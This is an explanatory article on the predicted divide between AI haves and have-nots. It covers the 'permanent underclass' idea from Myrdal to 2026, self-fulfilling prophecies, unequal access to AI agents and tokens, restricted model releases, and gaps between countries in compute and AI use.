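# AI haves and have-nots: the predicted divide, and whether pessimism about the economy can help bring it about

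## The prediction of a divided future and the warning against it

"AI haves and have-nots" refers to a division that many people expect artificial intelligence (AI) to create between the people, firms and countries that have capable AI and those that do not. Some forecasters expect a gap like earlier ones in income or internet access, which may narrow with time. Others expect it to be permanent, because machines will take over the work that has allowed people without wealth to build it. They call the people on the losing side a "permanent underclass".

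Other writers, including the economist Robert Shiller, fear that pessimism about AI could itself damage the economy. A worker who expects to lose her job may stop spending, and an employer who expects machines to replace staff may stop hiring. A person can reject both the prediction and the warning, or accept both, since an economy may be heading for a divide that frightened people then make worse.

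### The technology and its vocabulary

Most forecasts of a divide concern large language models, AI systems that learn from very large amounts of text and produce text or computer code on request. The most capable models at any given time are called frontier models. Only a few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, because training one takes an enormous amount of computing power, or compute. Running a trained model also takes compute, so companies meter its use in tokens, units of text often shorter than a word, and typically charge business customers by the token. Customers who can pay for more tokens can give a model longer tasks, or more tasks at once.

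The number of tokens matters most for AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. In the New York Times essay *Is Silicon Valley building a permanent underclass?*, Jasmine Sun (2026) likens an agent to a remote co-worker who lives inside the user's computer. Sun reports that many Anthropic engineers run several agents at once and leave them work to finish overnight.

These systems are already good at a wide range of office work. OpenAI's GDPval benchmark covers 44 occupations, from real estate broker to news analyst, and compares models' work with that of human professionals. Tejal Patwardhan, who leads frontier evaluations at OpenAI, told Sun in the spring of 2026 that models were winning more than 80 percent of the time, a few months after none had matched the experts. Beating a professional on a set task is easier than doing the whole job. But models have improved since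 the spring, and the leading laboratories have stronger models than the ones they sell, so the companies that make AI can use better models than anyone else.

### The underclass, from automation to AI

The word "underclass", from the Swedish for "lower class", came into American debate through the Swedish economist Gunnar Myrdal, whose book *Challenge to Affluence* appeared in the early 1960s. Myrdal argued that automation in factories and on farms was cutting demand for unskilled labour and many old crafts while raising demand for educated workers. As the economist Brad DeLong (2026) reconstructs the argument in *READING*, big firms made matters worse by hiring on credentials, tests and interviews, so the educated worked overtime while the rest faced long-term joblessness. Myrdal did not blame technology alone. In Sweden, where jobs were plentiful and the state paid for retraining and relocation,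 the same machines raised wages without leaving a large group of people shut out.

A reviewer of the book in The New York Review of Books in October 1963 explained why the exclusion might last. Earlier generations of displaced workers had sold their basic skills elsewhere, but the market for untrained labour was now shrinking everywhere, so people who lost their jobs became unemployable. They could no longer buy much, which also held back the growth of the industries that had let them go. The reviewer liked Myrdal's programme of reform but thought its central premise was "asserted rather than forcefully demonstrated".

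Five months later Myrdal joined the chemist Linus Pauling, the writer Michael Harrington and 23 others in a letter to President Lyndon Johnson. The group, the Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution (1964), called the combination of computers and self-regulating machines "cybernation". They argued that people in a market economy get the right to consume by holding a job, so if production needs less and less human labour, a growing number of people lose that right, however much the machines produce. As evidence they pointed to durable machines that cost as little as a third of the yearly wages of the worker they replaced, and to an official unemployment rate that had not fallen below 5.5 percent so far that decade. "A permanently depressed class is developing in the U.S.," they wrote. They also quoted Johnson's Secretary of Labor, Willard Wirtz, who said that population growth and technology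 were splitting the labour force into "haves" and "have-nots". In his account, people with skills in demand prospered, while the others faced permanent exclusion as both producers and consumers.

The forecast looked foolish almost at once, as growth was strong for the next decade and unemployment fell sharply. DeLong still takes Myrdal's long-run anxiety seriously, but concludes that Myrdal underestimated how much the American economy could grow.

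The word "underclass" stayed in use, but its meaning changed. Time's *Destitute and desperate in the land of plenty* used it for the poor whom Johnson's War on Poverty had failed to lift, despite tens of billions of dollars of public spending a year. In 1985, Crisis Magazine's *Empowering the Urban Underclass* used the exact phrase "permanent underclass", mostly for Black city-dwellers in their third or fourth generation on welfare. By then many writers defined the group by its behaviour. City Journal's *How AI Will Create a "Permanent Underclass"*, which criticises Sun, cites the traits that the economist Isabel Sawhill listed in 1989, among them violent crime, drug abuse, teen pregnancy and joblessness. It also doubts Sun's remark that the word became common in the 1960s as a name for factory workers left behind by automation. The documents of 1963 and 1964 largely support Sun, though Myrdal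 meant farm labourers and the unskilled as much as factory workers.

With AI, the phrase "permanent underclass" has returned to something near its first meaning. It spread around San Francisco from about 2025, often as a joke. In a column for The New Yorker, Kyle Chayka quotes a satirical X account that gave its readers two years to start a podcast and escape the permanent underclass. The entrepreneur Jayden Clark, who created the account, described to Chayka the future that AI hustlers imagine, in which nobody works and anyone who has not already got in can no longer move up. Chayka concludes that the fear behind the jokes is sincere.

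In Sun's full version of the theory, people have a limited time in which to build wealth. At some point AI and robots become good enough to replace human labour entirely, and from then on the rich can rent machines that work better and more cheaply than any person. People can no longer move up by earning wages, so everyone stays in the class they were in at that moment, and those without capital live on welfare. This permanence distinguishes the theory from an ordinary forecast of unemployment. A laid-off weaver or typist could learn another trade, and so could her children, but under this theory no trade remains in which hiring a person is better value than renting a machine.

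It is hard to establish how many people believe this. Sun relied on conversations, and found that people in the industry were gloomier in private than on the record. In June 2026 she told the political scientist Rory Truex, in *Will AI Create A Permanent Underclass?*, that the phrase "permanent underclass" was in many ways a meme and a hyperbole, and that she did not think most people in Silicon Valley sincerely believed it. But the vast majority of her contacts in AI did expect the technology, by default, to increase inequality and make it harder to rise. She also heard people in their twenties say they chose their jobs to escape the underclass. She writes that most economists and AI experts do not expect the full scenario.

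Some prominent figures still come close to it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2026 that AI might create an unemployed or very poorly paid underclass, beginning with people of "lower intellectual ability" and spreading as AI outpaces more of the population. Frederik Anseel's *Will AI make a few people much richer, but most people poorer?* takes its title question from a prediction by Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose research on neural networks underlies today's AI. It also quotes a blunter prediction from Mo Gawdat, a former executive of Google X, Google's development company: "Unless you're in the top 0.1 per cent, you're a peasant."

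### Access and ownership

Predictions like these treat two different gaps as one. An access divide is a gap in who can use AI, how good their AI is and how much of it they can run. Of two students writing the same dissertation, one may have a free chatbot and the other ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month when the news outlet EnterpriseAM described it and offered stronger reasoning, longer research and faster service. Nicolai Tangen, who runs Norway's sovereign wealth fund, fears the same split between countries that can and cannot afford AI.

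An ownership divide is a gap between people who own the capital that earns the income from AI, such as shares, data centres and robots, and people who don't. Suppose two colleagues have the same salary and use the same AI tools at work, but one has put money into a share fund for twenty years while the other has spent hers on rent. If AI raises company profits, the investor grows richer without doing anything, while the renter gains only if her pay goes up. Anseel, dean of the business school at the University of New South Wales, expects this gap to widen because salaries cannot keep pace with the boost that AI gives to capital.

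A person can be a have in access to AI and a have-not in ownership. A freelance designer with no savings who pays for the best subscription has excellent access but owns nothing, and her tools stop helping her if clients give the work to an AI agent themselves. A retired Norwegian who has never used a chatbot is in the reverse position, because the fund that Tangen runs holds shares in companies around the world on behalf of the Norwegian public.

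A cheap and capable model that anyone can run would greatly narrow the gap in access but might not narrow the gap in ownership at all. The ownership gap is the basis for Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel's argument that owners of capital could stay ahead for good. In the underclass theory, the two gaps eventually merge, because wealth buys access and access produces more wealth. Chayka summarizes the theory as saying that people with capital will buy compute and use it to do work that humans once did.

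### Forecasts that make themselves true

The warning depends on an idea that the sociologist Robert K. Merton illustrated with an invented bank in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948). One Wednesday in 1932, workers who are not usually paid until Saturday queue at the flourishing Last National Bank because of a rumour that it is insolvent. Each tries to rescue his own money, and the sight of the queue brings more depositors. Like any bank, this one has lent out much of what it took in and cannot call it all back in a day, so it can pay everyone eventually but not all at once. The bank fails because depositors believed the rumour, which was false until they acted on it.

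Merton defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a false account of a situation that leads people to act in new ways, which then make the account true. He contrasts this with astronomy, where predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. He also points out that whoever spread the rumour about the bank can cite its collapse as proof of having been right all along.

Many banks fail because they really are insolvent, and from the outside these failures look the same as those caused by depositors' beliefs. Michael Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, distinguishes the two by asking whether the outcome would have changed if people had believed something else and everything else had stayed the same. If so, the prophecy was self-fulfilling. If the bank would have failed anyway, the belief merely reflected the facts. Biggs also requires that at least some of the people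 involved misread what happened and think their belief was true from the start. He relaxes Merton's requirement that the belief be false at the outset. It can instead be arbitrary, meaning that a different belief would have created a different reality. This suits forecasts about AI, because nobody can yet say whether a statement about the economy of 2040 is true or false.

Merton's main concern was racial discrimination, and one of his cases comes close to a historical test of what would have happened without the false belief. White trade unionists kept Black workers out of their unions on the ground that they were strikebreakers. Many Black workers, jobless after the First World War and barred from the unions, did take jobs at plants on strike, since few others were open to them. In industries where unions later admitted them, the strikebreaking virtually disappeared. Biggs is less sure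 of another of Merton's examples, in which white Americans gave Black children poor schooling because they believed them less intelligent. If that belief was a cover for hatred, correcting it would not have improved the schooling, and the case is not a self-fulfilling prophecy. Similarly, when an employer gives AI as the reason for layoffs, that may not be the real reason.

Merton mentions the opposite case only in a footnote, under the name "suicidal prophecy". Here people believe a forecast, act to prevent the outcome, and so make the forecast fail. The more common name is self-defeating prophecy. Comparing what happens with and without belief gives four pure types:

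| Kind of forecast | If people believe it | If they do not |
|---|---|---|
| Merely correct | It happens | It happens |
| Merely mistaken | It does not happen | It does not happen |
| Self-fulfilling | It happens | It does not happen |
| Self-defeating | It does not happen | It happens |

A real forecast may not fit any single row, because belief may change only the size or date of the outcome. A failed forecast is also ambiguous without the comparison. If DeLong is right that Myrdal underestimated American growth, the underclass forecast of the 1960s was merely mistaken. But it was self-defeating to the extent that fears like Myrdal's helped bring about Johnson's anti-poverty programmes and those programmes prevented the outcome.

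People who repeat the forecast today often hope it will prompt action that keeps it from coming true. Sun calls an underclass "a policy choice" and wants plans for supporting workers before the disruption arrives. She told Truex that people inside the AI industry had urged her to publish to push politicians to act. Her critic at City Journal expects panic about AI, rather than AI itself, to create an underclass, by leading politicians to pay for a life without work. This resembles a self-fulfilling prophecy, but the two use "underclass" differently. Sun means people whom no employer needs, while her critic means people who could find work but have less reason to look for it.

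## How unequal access to AI becomes an advantage

Unequal access to AI matters when people with better AI use it to win something that others lose or miss, such as a lower price, a job or a lawsuit. A chatbot that only answers questions gives a modest advantage, because the user still has to do the work. AI agents do much of the work themselves. In *Agentic Inequality*, Sharp, Bilgin and colleagues (2026) argue that this sets agents apart from earlier technology. The title refers to the differences in power and outcomes that may arise when some people have no agents, or worse or fewer ones than others.

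### Availability, quality and quantity

Availability means being able to use at least one agent. The agent must be on sale and legal where the user lives, and the user needs a device and a connection that can run it. Sharp and colleagues add three conditions for this access to be useful: an affordable price, a language the user reads and enough skill to set the agent a sensible task. Access to a model alone is not enough, because an agent also needs software that lets it open files, search databases and operate other programs, and only a few companies offer good versions. Some people who could use agents choose not to, so counting every non-user as a have-not would exaggerate the divide.

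An agent's quality depends on the intelligence of its underlying model, its speed and reliability, the outside systems it can use and the way it behaves. An aggressive agent may do well in a negotiation and badly in customer service. Sharp and colleagues expect intelligence and the use of outside systems to matter most, but an agent can have one without the other. Even if cheap models become intelligent enough for most purposes, a bank or software platform can still decide whose agents may connect to its systems, and an agent that cannot connect can only give advice.

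Quantity is the number of agents a user can run. Several agents can try different approaches to a hard problem at the same time, or each take a separate task. A group of weaker agents sometimes outperforms one stronger agent, especially if the group uses a mix of models, instructions and tools.

Sharp and colleagues see two differences from older gaps in computer or internet access. One is that users can multiply agents. A better spreadsheet speeds up an accountant, who still works through one set of accounts at a time, whereas someone with fifty agents is closer to a manager with fifty staff. The other is that agents deal directly with one another. A family with slow internet might have missed a bargain, but agents can bid, plan and negotiate with each other for their users, faster than any person could follow. A difference in quality between two agents may therefore directly affect the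 price their users pay.

There is some evidence that this happens. The Decoder's *Survey finds Claude's weekly active users in the US skew far wealthier* mentions an Anthropic study in which stronger models negotiated better prices, while people using weaker models did not realise they were at a disadvantage. A customer who does not notice a loss has no reason to switch to a better agent. The total effect depends on how many deals people hand over to agents, and in August 2026 Sharp and colleagues thought agents were not yet widely used. Their paper presents a framework and contains no new measurements. They ask researchers to find out how much worse free agents perform than paid ones on the same tasks, and how agent use varies with income.

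### A tenant against a landlord's agents

Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, gives an invented example of the divide in *To Avoid a 'Tokenocracy,' Ensure Popular Access to AI Systems* (2026). A restaurant owner in Laredo has only a free chatbot that stops after five exchanges, while her landlord's lawyer has used AI to draft an eviction notice.

The advantage comes from spreading the price of AI over many cases. Suppose a landlord is trying to evict a tenant for unpaid rent, and the landlord's law firm buys ten of its staff a plan at $200 a month, the price of ChatGPT Pro. If the firm handles 200 evictions that month, the $2,000 total comes to $10 a case. The tenant has only one case, so the same plan would cost her $200, twenty times as much per case, in a month when she is already behind on the rent.

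Extra tokens soon stop helping on a single simple file. Suppose the eviction notice contains a legal mistake, and each agent that reads it has a 60 percent chance of spotting the mistake. If the agents' errors were independent, the chance that at least one of *n* agents spots it would be 1 − 0.4ⁿ, which is 84 percent for two agents, 94 percent for three and 97 percent for four. A fifth would add little. Copies of one model do worse than the formula implies, because they tend to miss the same things. In the extreme case, ten identical agents would find the mistake no more often than one. Sharp and colleagues cite research in which the returns from adding similar agents fell sharply. If the notice is valid and the tenant owes the money, more tokens may not help her at all.

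So most of the tenant's possible gain comes from her first competent agent. The firm gains more from putting one agent on each of its 200 files than from putting ten on hers. It can contest small points that it used to let go because a lawyer's time cost more than they were worth. Extra agents also keep helping for longer on hard problems, such as a commercial lawsuit with a million documents to search.

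Tenants were at a disadvantage before AI, since they usually lack lawyers and landlords usually have them. Frazier notes that in US deportation cases, having a lawyer lowers the chance of removal by 35 percentage points, though part of that may reflect which people manage to find one. AI could help the weaker side more, because a tenant would go from no advice to good advice, while a landlord would be adding to what a lawyer already provides. Frazier cites a Stanford study by Julian Nyarko in which law professors preferred AI answers to complex legal questions over other professors' answers 75 percent of the time. He doubts that tenants will get such a system under present arrangements. Large law firms are building their own systems, and people without lawyers are still unsure whether and how they may use AI in their cases.

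### Who has what

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI who joined Anthropic in May 2026, gave the best-known estimate of who has access to what. He posted it on X in October 2026, and the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻's *刚刚，Karpathy警告：全人类对AI的认知正在彻底撕裂* sets out his four tiers:

| People | Share of the world | Experience of AI |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 billion | 75% | Hardly any contact with large language models |
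| 1 to 2 billion | About 20% | Occasional use of free chatbots |
| About 20 million | 0.2% | Heavy professional use of the best commercial agents, in fields such as programming and mathematics |
| About 5,000 | 0.00006% | Direct access to the laboratories' unreleased systems |

Karpathy says people in the smallest group see thousands of agents work together for weeks on large software projects, find unknown security flaws and make scientific discoveries.

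The numbers are Karpathy's own rough estimates. They roughly fit a Microsoft figure, reported in 凤凰网's *Karpathy：全球见过AI真实能力的，只有5000人* (2026), that 18.8 percent of people aged 15 to 64 used generative AI in the second quarter of 2026. That is about a billion people, at the low end of what his lower tiers imply. The figure of 5,000 is harder to check from outside the laboratories, and Karpathy now works at one.

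Karpathy gives three reasons for the gulf between the tiers, and price is only part of the first. First, free users, paying users and laboratory staff get different products. Second, someone who asks only small questions would see little of a frontier model's ability even with full access. Third, models are strongest at tasks such as coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer during training and where companies earn the most. His tiers therefore measure what people have seen AI do, not the advantage they get from it. People can also move between tiers quickly. In October 2025 he thought good agents might need another ten years of work, and two months later he wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer.

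Surveys agree that people with higher incomes use AI more, but not on the size of the gap. AEI's *Who Benefits from AI* reports a Financial Times and Focaldata poll of American and British workers in which more than 60 percent of high earners used AI daily, compared with 16 percent of lower earners. The Decoder reports that 44 percent of high earners in the US used no AI, according to a survey by the research group Epoch AI and the pollster Ipsos in March and April 2026. The two polls covered different groups, the first only workers and the second US adults in general.

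Which AI product people use also varies with income. beSpacific's *Claude users skew towards higher-income households; Meta towards lower-income* quotes survey results in which 80 percent of Claude's weekly users lived in households earning $100,000 or more, compared with 37 percent of Meta AI's users and about half of all US adults. The share for the other major services was between 56 and 64 percent. Claude has a free version, so the skew may have as much to do with its users' jobs as with what they can pay.

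Richer users also report larger benefits. In Census Bureau data cited by AEI, 53 percent of AI users earning over $150,000 said that AI made them more productive, compared with 30 percent of those earning under $25,000. But people are poor judges of this. 凤凰网's *全球只有5000人能用上最强AI，卡帕西：80亿人正被加速甩开* (2026) describes an experiment with the tools of early 2025 in which experienced programmers took 19 percent longer with AI, yet overestimated how much it helped them. The tools have improved a great deal since then, but the survey still measures only what people believe.

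Few people pay for AI themselves, whatever their income. Consumer Edge's *AI Goes Mainstream as Adoption Doubles Yet the Income Spread Widens*, based on card payments, puts the share in early 2026 at between 2.4 and 3.7 percent in every income group up to $150,000 and at about 5 percent above that. Bank of America Institute's *Not quite mAInstream* (2026) finds that about 3 percent of the bank's households pay, and that median spending grew fastest in February among those earning $75,000 to $125,000. The differences among people who do pay are much larger. According to figures from the investment firm a16z in the second 凤凰网 article, the top 1 percent of paying users bring in 19.5 percent of consumer AI revenue and the bottom half bring in 16.6 percent, so the average customer in the top 1 percent spends almost 60 times as much as one in the bottom half. Spending is only a rough guide to token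 use, but it suggests that people differ far more in how much AI they use than in whether it is available to them.

Card payment data don't include the AI that employers provide. In an Ipsos (2026) survey of 373 Americans who used AI for work, 33 percent said they got it from their employer and 11 percent said they got it both from their employer and on their own account. Half used a personal subscription or no subscription. Many people therefore get good AI through a good job, and if they lose the job, they may lose the AI too.

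The largest firms appear to be ahead. Frazier reports that Fortune 500 companies get tokens first when they are scarce, and that Microsoft estimates 80 percent of these companies use AI agents. Microsoft sells agents and counts any firm with active ones, so its estimate may not show how much work the agents do. Sharp and colleagues describe how a dominant firm's lead could grow. Its private data make its agents better, better agents attract more customers, and the customers supply more data. They also describe how cheap agents could instead let a start-up run operations that once needed a large staff.

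IANS's *US* (2026) reports a November 2026 speech by Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, the US central bank. Barr said competition between AI companies had so far kept access relatively broad, but warned that small businesses could struggle to get comparable technology if a few developers came to dominate.

The evidence on whether AI widens the gap between places is mixed. The Washington Post's *The rich are getting richer in a whole new way* (2026) reported in August mounting evidence that AI was helping the richest people and cities pull further ahead. Frazier's summary of that report adds that disadvantaged regions have lagged behind in using AI. However, Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that American states were slowly converging in their use of Claude. The ten states with the highest use accounted for 38 percent of use per person, down from 40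 percent in the previous report. Both findings can be true, because use can spread to new places while most of the money still goes to a few cities. Anthropic's data also cover only Claude, whose users are unusually well off, and they count a conversation about a football match as use, just like a programming task.

People who start using AI early may keep their lead through practice, even after others gain the same access. PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10% more and the gap is widening* reports Anthropic data showing that long-standing users get better results than newcomers. Some of this difference could arise because people who get poor results tend to give up.

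### Early and restricted release

The top tier exists because laboratories use their best systems before they sell them, often for weeks or months while staff test a finished model. The company may then offer the model to a small group of outsiders before opening it to everyone, or withhold some of its abilities. OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in stages in 2019, publishing a small version in February and the full one in November while it watched for misuse such as mass-produced disinformation. In April 2026 Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding security flaws, to selected organisations.

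The safety argument is strongest for abilities that help attackers and defenders alike. A model that can find unknown flaws in widely used software helps both the people who maintain the software and anyone who wants to break into it. If the maintainers get the model first, they can repair the flaws before criminals look for them. If everyone gets it at once, an attacker needs only one unrepaired flaw. Withdrawing a hosted model later does not undo a theft.

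Critics object that the people who decide on these limits also benefit from them. Gavriel Cohen's *Don't Go Quietly Into the AI Night* (2026) describes a "technical clergy" that builds frontier systems, has privileged access to them and decides which capabilities everyone else may have. Cohen runs a company that makes software for AI agents, so he has a commercial interest in wide access, but the advantage he describes is real. A laboratory can use an unreleased model to help build its successor. A bank or software company with early access can improve its products and repair its systems while its competitors wait. Small organisations without early access, such as a local hospital, may stay exposed even though the restriction is meant to protect the public.

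The advantage to insiders depends on how long the delay lasts and what it covers. A few weeks of testing gives them a small lead, but they would keep their lead if the gap were permanent. The security argument applies only to dangerous abilities, not to better bookkeeping or translation. However, one general model does all these things, so a company that wants to release the harmless part has to trust its filters to block the rest.

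### The "token divide", "tokenocracy" and public access

In *The AI revolution threatens a 'token divide'*, Tom Wheeler (2026), a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, warns that falling prices alone will not close the gap in access to AI. Sharp and colleagues give two reasons why he might be right: complex tasks take more tokens, and more capable models usually cost more per token. A user who always wants the best model may therefore pay as much as before, even as the price of any given ability falls. But they also think a good-enough model may serve for most everyday purposes. Filling in a benefits form has a fixed standard, and once a cheap model can meet it, a better one adds little. Wheeler's warning is more convincing for negotiations, job applications and lawsuits, where people need to do better than their opponents or rivals.

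Frazier uses the word "tokenocracy" for a society in which justice, opportunity and political influence go to whoever has the largest AI budget. As a remedy he proposes a "Token Floor", under which Congress would create an AI Access Fund and the Treasury would negotiate bulk purchases from certified providers. Every American would get a monthly allowance of tokens to spend on any certified model, for legal help, translation or anything else. The money would come from a charge on the revenue of large frontier developers or from the Universal Service Fund, which already subsidises telephone and broadband access. Free choice of model is central to the plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has suggested a similar idea, giving every citizen a monthly slice of a future model, but Frazier objects that this would leave one private company in control.

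The cost is a serious difficulty. An allowance of $20 a month, about the price of a basic subscription, would cost about $62 billion a year for some 260 million American adults. Limiting it to people in households earning under $50,000, who make up 24 percent of adults in the Epoch AI and Ipsos data, would cut that to about $15 billion. The Universal Service Fund spends roughly $8 billion a year, and using that money for tokens would take it away from the broadband connections that poorer users need to reach AI at all. Bulk discounts and unclaimed allowances would lower the bill, and a charge on developers could raise more money, though developers might pass it on to their customers.

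Price is not the only barrier. Free chatbots exist, and many well-off people do not use AI. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* describes a June 2025 Census Bureau survey in which 35 percent of households used AI to find information, but only 14 percent of people trusted what it told them. In *AI Literacy*, Lund and Teel (2026) argue that education also matters because AI multiplies the abilities people already have. An expert can do sophisticated work faster, while someone with little schooling gets answers they cannot easily check. They rely more on theory than on measurement. If they are right, a token allowance would mainly help people with a serious problem who already use a free chatbot and keep reaching its limits.

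Sharp and colleagues suggest a broader goal, which they call "universal basic agency". They borrow the philosopher John Rawls's idea of a primary good, which is useful whatever a person wants from life and to which every citizen has a claim. On this view, the state should ensure that everyone can use an agent of sufficient quality, even if some people have better ones or more of them. They leave open whether the state should run a public agent or subsidise private ones, and warn that a single provider could lock users in and weaken competition.

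Any such minimum would leave richer users ahead in direct contests. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict the stronger side, and Sharp and colleagues think that caps on agents' power could hold back innovation. A cheaper answer for the tenant may be to share the cost of AI, as the landlord's lawyers do. A legal aid office with ten $200 plans and 200 clients would also pay $10 a case, and its staff could tell a sound defence from one the model had made up.

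## Countries that build frontier AI and countries that do not

Most frontier AI developers are American, so the US government could charge them to fund a public token allowance. Portugal and Kenya have no frontier developers to charge. Their citizens can often buy the same subscriptions as Americans, but the payments go abroad and a foreign government can interrupt access.

### Where the chips and the companies are

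Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips. The American company Nvidia leads in designing them, TSMC in Taiwan dominates their manufacture, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print the most advanced ones. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, in *Compute North vs. Compute South*, drew the first map of where developers can rent such chips. In October 2023 they checked 187 "cloud regions", or clusters of data centres, run by three American and three Chinese companies. They place a country in the "Compute North" if it hosts chips suited to training AI models, in the "Compute South" if its chips are better suited to running existing models, and in a "Compute Desert" if it has no AI chips for hire.

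Only 30 countries had a cluster with AI chips, and the rest of the world was a "compute desert." China had 27 of these clusters, the United States had 22, and all other countries together had 52. The American clusters had far better chips. Nine clusters offered the H100, Nvidia's most powerful chip at the time, and eight of them were in the United States and one was in the Netherlands. The OECD, a club of mostly wealthy countries that publishes a newer version of the map, also counts the older A100 as a training chip. By that standard, 17 of the 30 countries had training chips in 2023 and belonged to the "Compute North," and the other 13 belonged to the "Compute South." The names match income only loosely, since India was in the North and Switzerland in the South.

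The census recorded which chips a cluster had but not how many, because cloud companies keep the quantities secret. It also left out private data centres and Google's own chips, and it is now three years old. The experts interviewed by Lehdonvirta and colleagues generally thought that American sites had more of any given chip, so a full count would probably show even more concentration.

Frontier models come from even fewer countries. *Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI as American-owned, and DeepSeek and Alibaba as Chinese-owned. It places two companies in a second rank, Mistral in France and G42 in the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

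### What renting costs

Suppose a Portuguese company pays a clerk €20,000 a year and replaces her with an AI agent rented from an American company for €5,000 a year. The Portuguese company gains €15,000 and the clerk loses €20,000, so Portugal is €5,000 poorer, the amount of the fee that went abroad. If the clerk then finds work that pays more than €5,000, Portugal comes out ahead. When an American company makes the same replacement, the fee becomes income for other Americans, so total American income need not fall even if the clerk never works again. A country that rents AI from abroad therefore depends more on finding new work for the people AI replaces.

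The Portuguese treasury also loses the tax on the clerk's wages and gains only the tax on her employer's extra profit, which governments usually tax more lightly than wages. The AI company's profit is taxable wherever the company records it. Irwin and colleagues explain that multinationals often transfer software and other intangible assets to subsidiaries in low-tax countries and then record the profit there.

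A country that rents compute abroad also has less control over it. A government can inspect and regulate machines on its own territory, but other states may contest its attempts to enforce its laws abroad. Lehdonvirta and colleagues therefore expect countries that host compute to have more say over AI than countries that only use compute hosted elsewhere. A host country has less say if an American company owns the data centre, because American law can require the company to hand over data it stores in other countries.

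### Access by permission

The United States has restricted exports of advanced chips to China since 2022. Nvidia then made weaker versions for the Chinese market, and the US government soon restricted those too. But Chinese laboratories could still use Nvidia chips by renting time in data centres outside China.

An American rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts this route. It requires a licence for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that the Chinese laboratory Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this access entirely.

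The rule also constrains countries that host data centres. A Malaysian operator, for instance, could own the building and the chips and still need the US government's permission to serve a large Chinese customer. A country that hosts compute is part of the Compute North but does not fully control who uses the chips.

### The "permanent periphery"

In *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, an essay in the magazine Asterisk, the policy writer Anton Leicht applies the idea of a permanent underclass to the 193 countries that have no frontier developer. For the sake of argument, he accepts the underclass theorists' premises that AI keeps improving, that American developers collect most of the gains, and that power goes to whoever uses the best AI most effectively.

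Americans have protections that foreigners lack. Their government can tax or regulate the developers, AI revenues enlarge their tax base, and they can vote for redistribution. A Belgian who loses a job to an American model can vote only for politicians who have no authority over the company that built it.

Access to the best models may also shrink. Developers worry about misuse, about rivals who train cheap copies on a model's answers, and about running short of tokens, and they can ease all three worries by serving trusted American customers first. Leicht cites several events from 2026. When Anthropic restricted its Mythos model in April, its first list of users included no firm or government outside the United States, and the US government intervened when the company wanted to expand the list. Later, the Trump administration used export-control powers in a dispute with Anthropic, effectively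 cutting off global access to Claude Fable 5, then the leading model. Anthropic now sells a newer version to the public, but foreign customers learned that they could lose access over a dispute that didn't involve them.

The harm reaches countries whether or not they have access to frontier AI. An Italian machine maker loses orders if an American rival uses AI to design and build more cheaply, and Italian hospitals face criminals who have AI tools. Making AI safe does not remove this risk, because even a perfectly safe model that does exactly what its American user wants will help that user take the Italian firm's customers. Leicht concludes that the better AI works for its makers, the more it may disrupt everyone else.

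Governments may then make things worse by trying to protect themselves. If Italy requires its firms to use a weaker domestic model, their products become more expensive or worse, so those firms need protection too, and protection spreads from one industry to the next. Taiwan and South Korea once sheltered their industries and later rejoined world markets successfully, but they were growing faster than the countries outside. Leicht thinks that ageing, anxious "middle powers", such as those in Europe, would fall further behind and find rejoining more painful every year. They would still grow, and might live well by today's standards, but they would lose influence over a world that others were transforming, which is why he describes them as a periphery rather than an underclass.

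The weakest step in the argument is Leicht's warning that a lasting two-month lag in access could compound quickly. If a country follows the same path as the leader two months late, and the leader grows by 5 percent a year, the leader stays about 0.8 percent richer. At 30 percent a year, far beyond anything a large economy has achieved, the lead would be about 4.5 percent. The gap keeps widening only if the lag lengthens, or if being first lets a company win something it can keep, such as a market or a patent. Leicht points to finance and cyberattack, where a good-enough model may be useless against a better one, and he expects followers to struggle as compute becomes more expensive. So far followers have stayed within months of the frontier, partly through Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download. Moonshot's forecast suggests that export controls could lengthen that lag.

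Leicht proposes that countries without frontier AI trade for access to it. They can offer land, electricity or money for American data centres in return for a guaranteed share of the models run there, and Washington would lose working compute if it broke the deal. They can also specialise in things that AI developers cannot do without, such as ASML's machines, South Korean memory chips or German and Japanese manufacturing. At home, Leicht recommends Danish "flexicurity", which makes it easy to dismiss workers but gives them generous temporary benefits and retraining. This advice suits Germany much better than Malawi, and Leicht concedes that poorer countries have less to bargain with.

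### How much each country uses AI

Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) provides the broadest measure of AI use. It estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product during each period. A September 2026 article on the Thai news site RYT9 gives the second-quarter figures. "Global North" and "Global South" here roughly mean rich and developing countries, regardless of where AI chips are located.

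| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap in points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap in AI use between the global North and South is widening in percentage points, as Microsoft says, but the ratio has hardly changed. In the latest quarter, use grew slightly faster in the South, by 5.2 percent compared with 4.7 percent in the North.

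Much of the difference in AI use comes from older gaps, such as the one in internet access. About 90 percent of people in the Global North use the internet, compared with 66 percent in the South. Assuming that only people online used AI, about 31 percent of them did so in the North in early 2026 and 23 percent in the South, which lowers the ratio between the two regions from 1.8 to 1.3. Microsoft's 2025 *AI Diffusion Report* found that countries whose main languages offer developers little text to train on, such as Malawi and Laos, use AI less even after adjusting for income and internet access.

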